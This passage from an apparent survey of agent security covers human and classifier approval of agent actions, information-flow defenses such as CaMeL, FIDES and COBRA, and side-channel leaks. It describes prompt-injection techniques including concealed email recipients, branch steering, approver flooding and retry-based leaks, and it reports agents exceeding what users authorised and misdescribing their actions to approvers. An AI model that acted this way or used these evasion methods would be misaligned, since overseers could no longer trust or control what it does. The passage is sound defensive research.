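Evidence from 2026 suggests that the simulated reviewer is more attentive than real users. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, because most requests are harmless.

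To distinguish carelessness from justified trust, Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and, at one point in each session, replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing manual approval with an automated check. Even so, the testers caught so few dangerous commands that real developers could catch several times as many and still miss most of them.

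Surveys give a more flattering picture. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests: 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate how careful they are, so the true share of careful readers may be lower.

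Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people who do not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. They did much better than Anthropic's testers, but they saw few requests, each described in plain language, and no attacker caused the overreach.

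Yan had another group first write their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. This group blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left the decision for later, and then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about, compared with 40% for participants without rules. Writing rules may have given people a false sense of security, though the experiment cannot show why they approved more.

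People's scrutiny may also decline over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second half, and the number of comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth to the last. Reviews of human-written code in the same projects did not become more lenient. But the agents' code may have improved during this time, which would make approving more of it reasonable.

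### What an approval request shows

Even a careful reviewer can judge only what the request shows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the actions went ahead without review, sometimes because the user had turned off approval requests. In 31, the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run `setup.py` does not show what the script will do.

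A misled agent may also describe its action falsely. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to email a report to their boss. The agent adds a hidden copy to an attacker's address and leaves this out of its description. The researchers showed the request to 15 language models acting as approvers. All 15 approved it when they saw the agent's description, and all 15 refused when trusted software instead listed the actual recipients from the tool call.

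Across all of Kodathala and colleagues' tests with these models, showing the models the real call raised the share of attacks they caught from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. The researchers did not test people, so the size of the improvement for human reviewers is unknown.

Once a person approves a call, it must run exactly as approved. In four of the eight agent frameworks where this could be tested, something could still change the call after approval. None of the seven frameworks where repeated approval requests could be tested limited their number within a run. The researchers' own system does limit them, but flooding a simulated human approver with requests still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time.

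Another remedy is to ask people less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that have the user approve a whole plan, and others that ask only when an action would leave a sandbox. Anthropic's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests, which suggests that people take plans more seriously. However, they may reject a plan because they want the work done differently, not because they have noticed a danger.

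Approving a plan would not protect Bob's document, because the attacker's address or file name appears only when the agent reads the meeting notes. An approval request just before the agent sends the email could show that the attachment is the payroll. The user knows which document they meant, so they can stop the email, but only if they read the file name.

### Letting a model approve actions

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, an automated alternative to human approval, the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. Fixed rules still handle some actions, such as reading files, and a language model classifier judges the rest. The classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers. The testers refused only six that it allowed, so requiring approval from both would have blocked 943 (89.6%). An expert reviewing one important change might add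 much more than the average tester did.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls or the agent's own explanations, so neither an attacker's web page nor a misled agent's reasoning can influence it directly. A separate filter scans tool results and warns the agent about suspicious text. An injection succeeds only if the agent acts on it despite any warning and the classifier then allows the action.

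In an earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. The 52 actions were taken by agents that had overstepped while trying to help, not by attackers. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. For example, a request to clean up some code does not authorise overwriting its history. The classifier also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff.

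Anthropic also limits repeated attempts against Claude Code's classifier. After the classifier blocks three requests in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. But the attacker's next request then goes to a person, who may be easier to get past.

The classifier's effect on prompt injection is harder to measure, because newer models resist many attacks without it. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Without auto mode, the average success rate was 0.09%. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, so the test does not measure how well auto mode resists attacks adapted to it.

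Unlike LivePI's filter, auto mode's classifier can allow actions that would otherwise need the user's approval, so an attacker who gets past it can do anything the fixed rules and the sandbox permit. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### When rules or labels are missing

Filters and reviewers can partly compensate for an incomplete policy. Aljumaily and colleagues removed rules from the strongest monitor at random and measured the mean harm from a compromised model:

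| Share of rules present | Monitor alone | With approval triggered by severity or taint |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| 80% | 1.62 | 0.80 |
| 60% | 3.21 | 2.17 |
| 40% | 5.32 | 4.43 |
| 0% | 10.00 | 10.00 |

With a fifth of the rules missing, human approval halved the harm, but the result was slightly worse than with a complete policy and no reviewer. When more rules were missing, the reviewer faced more malicious requests and made less difference.

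In this simulation, a missing rule leaves an action open to the attacker, so harm reaches 10 when no rules remain. The table therefore applies to forgotten restrictions and does not cover permissions forgotten under a default-deny policy.

Missing taint labels did less damage. When the system lost all of them, harm with the strongest monitor returned to 0.69, the same as without a reviewer, but there were still no severe actions.

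The hardened argument checks left more for the reviewer to do. When a person approved every call scored 8 or higher, a compromised model carried out severe actions in 1.7% of runs, whether or not the labels worked. Raising the threshold to 10 reduced the reviewer's workload and made little difference to that rate while the labels were complete, because taint still triggered approval requests for the other severe calls. Without the labels, nobody reviewed those calls, and the rate rose to 7.7%.

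## What a correct policy still lets through

Even when no rule or label is missing and the monitor checks every call, an attacker can do harm through the actions that the policy allows. The attacker can change what a permitted email says, mislead the person who reads the agent's answer, or influence a decision that the user has left to untrusted content. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), which presents a system that type-checks an agent's code before running it, argues that an injection causes real harm only by sending private data to an unauthorised destination or by triggering a capability the agent did not have. The three attacks described above can cause harm without doing either.

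### False content in a permitted email

Suppose the user asks the agent to send Bob the proposal with a summary of the costs. The agent takes Bob's address from the staff directory and attaches the right file. But it bases the summary on meeting notes that an attacker has edited, so the email gives a false price or links to a fake login page. Bob may then approve the wrong budget or type in his password. A correct policy would still allow the email, because Bob is permitted to read everything in it and the agent used only the tools it needed.

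A rule can check an email's recipient against a list of acceptable recipients written in advance, but nobody can list every acceptable summary, and ordinary code cannot tell whether a sentence is true. A provenance rule could avoid judging the email's text by requiring it to come only from trusted sources, but then the agent could not send a summary of anything a stranger might have edited.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) describes COBRA, a monitor that checks each web request an agent makes against the operations and values that the user's task permits. On WASP, a benchmark of web attacks, COBRA blocked all 19 attacks that needed a forbidden request, provided it had a detailed list of each site's operations. The policy did not rule out the other two attacks, which depended on the meaning of text that the agent had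 permission to post.

Sometimes a policy depends on a value that the request does not contain. A shop's checkout request may list the items but not the total, so COBRA cannot reliably enforce a price limit. It would have to read the price from the screen, where an advertisement or a review can display a false one. A simple rule could enforce the limit if a narrower checkout tool required the total in each call and the shop rejected a wrong one.

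An email tool could also be restricted to fixed wording with a few blanks, with ordinary code copying the price from the proposal. That would keep out the attacker's link, but the agent could no longer write everyday emails. A filter may recognise a link to a known malicious site, but a false price looks like any other. A user who reviews the email can correct the price only if they read that far and know the right one.

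### Answers that mislead the user

Some injections only change what the agent tells the user. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers explicitly exclude these text-to-text attacks from its aims. For example, a user might ask for a summary of three emails. Costa and colleagues point out that one email could instruct the quarantined model to return an empty summary. A subtler instruction could make the model leave out a complaint in another email, or advise the user to ring the attacker's number, a call that no monitor would check.

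A dishonest email can mislead a reader even without an agent. But here the attacker's email also changes what the user learns from the other two emails, and the user may never see the text that caused this.

Checking the answer as if it were a tool call does not solve the problem. FIDES normally treats answers as harmless, though Costa and colleagues note that its monitor could apply policies to them. But a summary of untrusted emails is itself untrusted, so a rule against untrusted answers would block every such summary, whether accurate or misleading.

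These attacks also affect how researchers count successes. With policies on, AgentDojo's scoring recorded 3 successful attacks against FIDES and 14 against a simpler version whose planner could never open hidden variables. Costa and colleagues inspected the runs and revised both figures to zero, because the scoring had counted calls that the policies blocked, actions that the policies allowed, and altered text that did not change the agent's steps. Zero is a fair count of policy violations, but an attacker's text may still have reached someone.

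An answer can also be wrong without an attack. In tests with industrial equipment data, *Can CaMeLs Talk?* found that agents sometimes returned readings for a different machine or period when they could not retrieve the requested ones. The requesting agent could continue without noticing because it had written its whole program before the data arrived. Code could catch the error by comparing the machine and dates in the response with those in the request, but not if the response is a prose summary without those fields.

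Summarising each email in a separate model call would help if the interface showed the summaries side by side with the senders' names. An attacker could then distort only the summary of their own email. An output filter like the one Tallam and Miller propose can look for suspicious links and instructions, but it may find nothing suspicious in a summary that leaves something out.

### When an email decides what happens next

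Users also ask agents to act on what untrusted text says. Costa and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads the user's latest three emails and, if one requests a meeting, adds it to the calendar. A policy that stops untrusted text from influencing actions has to block this task. If the planner reads the emails and keeps its authority, an attacker can email it other instructions. CaMeL can ask the user to approve the event, but this leaves the user with part of the work, and an attacker can try to get the user to approve carelessly. Narisetty and colleagues call this the deepest open problem they discuss, because nobody has worked out in general which of these tasks a system can secure.

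FIDES can limit what the emails tell the planner:

1. The agent fetches the emails and stores their untrusted contents in hidden variables.
2. A quarantined model answers whether any of them requests a meeting. It can return only yes or no.
3. The planner reads that answer.
4. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into another hidden variable.
5. The planner passes that variable to the calendar tool.

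An attacker can cause a false yes and choose the details of the event, but cannot make the planner delete files. How much harm a false one-bit answer can do depends on what the planner does with it. It may be acceptable for a calendar, since the user wanted strangers to be able to propose meetings, but not for a payment. If the user asks the agent to pay an invoice when an email confirms delivery, a false yes releases the money.

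Costa and colleagues left this restriction out of their AgentDojo tests because most of the tasks did not need it.

### What restricted data types recover

Jacob and colleagues restrict what an agent can receive from untrusted text to numbers, yes-or-no values and fixed choices. They tested this restriction on three agents that cannot do their work without information from such text.

| Agent | What reaches the planner | Tasks completed: undefended | Restricted types | Attack success: undefended | Restricted types |
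|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | Two scores from 0 to 10 for each review | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0.0% |
| Meeting scheduling | Time slots that the other person suggests | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% |
| Bug fixing | Type of bug, likely size of the fix, file numbers and line numbers | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0.0% |

The first two agents lost no performance, because a few scores or time slots contained almost everything the planner needed. A bug report is harder to reduce to such values because its explanation often matters. To partly compensate, the team had another model write three repair plans without seeing the report. A quarantined judge that could see the report then returned only the number of the best plan. The agent still fixed about a third fewer bugs, and the team needed considerable testing to choose the fields.

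The zeros follow from the design but do not cover false information. A fake review can still earn a score of 10. The shopping agent uses the median score, so one fake among many honest reviews changes little, but an attacker who writes most of the reviews controls the result. In the bug-fixing agent, a false report could point the planner at working code, which it might damage while looking for a fault.

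Free text can also reach the user without the planner reading it. The scheduling agent copies the meeting's description into the user's calendar through a hidden variable, so a deceptive link in the description would still work.

### Steering the agent between planned branches

A plan written in advance can also let untrusted data choose which branch the agent takes. Agents that operate a computer rely heavily on branches, because their planner has to prepare for many possible screens. The plans that Foerster and colleagues generated averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four in CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo. Their fake cookie notice is an example of branch steering, in which an attacker gets the agent to take a harmful branch that the planner had already written.

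Zingrillo and colleagues built STEER-Bench, a set of 101 tasks, to measure the problem. On the 74 attack cases that all the agents could run, attacks succeeded 90.5% of the time against an ordinary agent and 87.8% of the time against Foerster and colleagues' planner, which had no data-flow policies. Fixing the plan in advance barely helped, though the benchmark deliberately concentrates on attacks of this kind.

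COBRA reduced the rate to zero across the benchmark's 199 attack cases by giving each branch its own limits. Before the agent reads any untrusted content, the planner specifies which sites, operations and values each branch may use. An attacker may still steer the agent into the wrong branch, but a proxy blocks any request that exceeds that branch's limits. COBRA kept 97% of the earlier planner's utility on the benchmark and wrongly blocked legitimate actions in 4 of 138 runs. However, a model wrote the limits. The team checked them in 30 cases against expectations it had written by hand, and found 28 correct, one too strict and one too loose.

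These limits do not verify the condition that decides which permitted action an agent takes. Suppose a user asks an agent to approve a loan if the applicant's documents are in order. The policy permits both approval and rejection, so forged documents can lead the agent to approve the loan without exceeding any limit.

COBRA handles this by asking the user before the plan is final. One test used a simulated user and 11 tasks that lacked a necessary value, such as a delivery address. When the user supplied the value, COBRA completed 10 of the 11 tasks in runs without an attack, and no attack succeeded. When the user instead told it to use the record on file, which an attacker could edit, COBRA stopped each time and completed none of the tasks.

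Automatic checks on what the agent sees have done less well. Foerster and colleagues compared the screen with the page's underlying code and had a second model review the first model's findings. A fake cookie notice got past the code check on some kinds of banner, and the second model could not reliably reject fake notices without also rejecting real ones. Small changes to an advertisement's pixels got past both checks.

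### Leaks through counts, errors and timing

A side channel reveals information through how a program behaves, even when the data it sends is harmless. Suppose an agent makes one web request for each person on a confidential redundancy list. No request contains a name, but whoever runs the website can count the requests and learn how many people will lose their jobs. If a program stops with an error whenever a private figure is too high, an outsider can learn something about the figure by noticing that the next step never happened. The time a step takes can also depend on private data.

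CaMeL's developers analysed this weakness in their own system. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the developers demonstrated two working leaks, one through an indirect dependency and one through an error that an attacker could trigger. They also described a timing leak that their implementation reduces, and concluded that CaMeL "is vulnerable to side-channel attacks".

Label tracking misses many of these leaks because it follows values, and here the information is in the program's decisions. CaMeL does cover some decisions. If a program sends an email only when a private bank balance is high, CaMeL treats everything in that branch as private and blocks the email. But Garby and colleagues found a gap, which arises because CaMeL updates labels only for steps that run. If a private value causes the program to skip a step that would have changed a variable, the variable keeps its public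 label, even though its unchanged value reveals something private. A later email that depends on this variable can then go out. Adding policy rules would not help, because they would rely on the same wrong label.

A single refusal may reveal one bit of private data. CaMeL's label tracking does not cover the code that manages retries, and Garby and colleagues explain that enough retries could reveal an entire secret, one bit at a time. The multi-agent version in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* avoids this by not retrying failed programs, but it also loses the chance to recover from an ordinary mistake.

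Exploiting a side channel is usually harder than planting a false price. In CaMeL, the attacker does not write the program, so they need one whose behaviour already reveals information, and they must be able to observe the result.

Closing every such channel could also prevent much ordinary work. Costa and colleagues accepted some of these leaks in FIDES because they considered full noninterference "too restrictive". Under noninterference, an agent that had used any tool that might read private data could no longer use a tool whose effects outsiders might see.

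Garby and colleagues show that a stronger guarantee need not reduce task completion so much on every kind of task. They designed a small programming language for agents and gave a machine-checked proof that every program in it satisfies a form of noninterference. The guarantee still allows a program to leak information by whether it finishes. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, their agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policies turned off, and 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. But most banking attacks try to move money or change an account, so this result is little evidence of how much keeping secrets would reduce task completion.

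Timing is particularly hard to hide. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) cites research showing that random delays and other efficient countermeasures still leak information. Only sending at a constant rate defeats a determined observer, and that requires sending traffic even when the agent has nothing to send. The paper also argues that labels cannot follow data through a model's reasoning, so its monitor keeps a running limit on how much information can leave. This limits even leaks of a kind nobody anticipated, but a small allowance may still be enough to reveal the answer to a yes-or-no question.

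Some narrower measures add less overhead. Tallam and Miller propose limiting how often a program can repeat a step, combining many requests into one, and making the program follow the same steps whether it succeeds or fails. For example, sending one bulk request instead of one per person would hide how many people are on the redundancy list. A filter or human reviewer is unlikely to notice this kind of leak, because each separate request looks harmless.

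### Attacks that stay within the policy

Researchers have tested these harms much less than attacks that need a forbidden call. Narisetty and colleagues propose a next study of an adaptive attack that uses only allowed actions. In their proposed protocol, the attacker knows the full policy and could forge the apparent source of data, persuade the user to approve an action, or probe for side channels. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated adaptive attackers but did not study covert channels.

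STEER-Bench comes closer to testing this, because many of its attacks use branches that the planner wrote. But COBRA stopped them by enforcing limits that the harmful actions exceeded. Its result of zero successful attacks does not show what would happen if an attacker studied those limits and looked for the most damaging action they allow.

Such a test would also need a different way to score success. A record of tool calls can show that Bob received an email with the right attachment, but someone would have to compare the price in the message with the price in the proposal to find out whether the attack worked.
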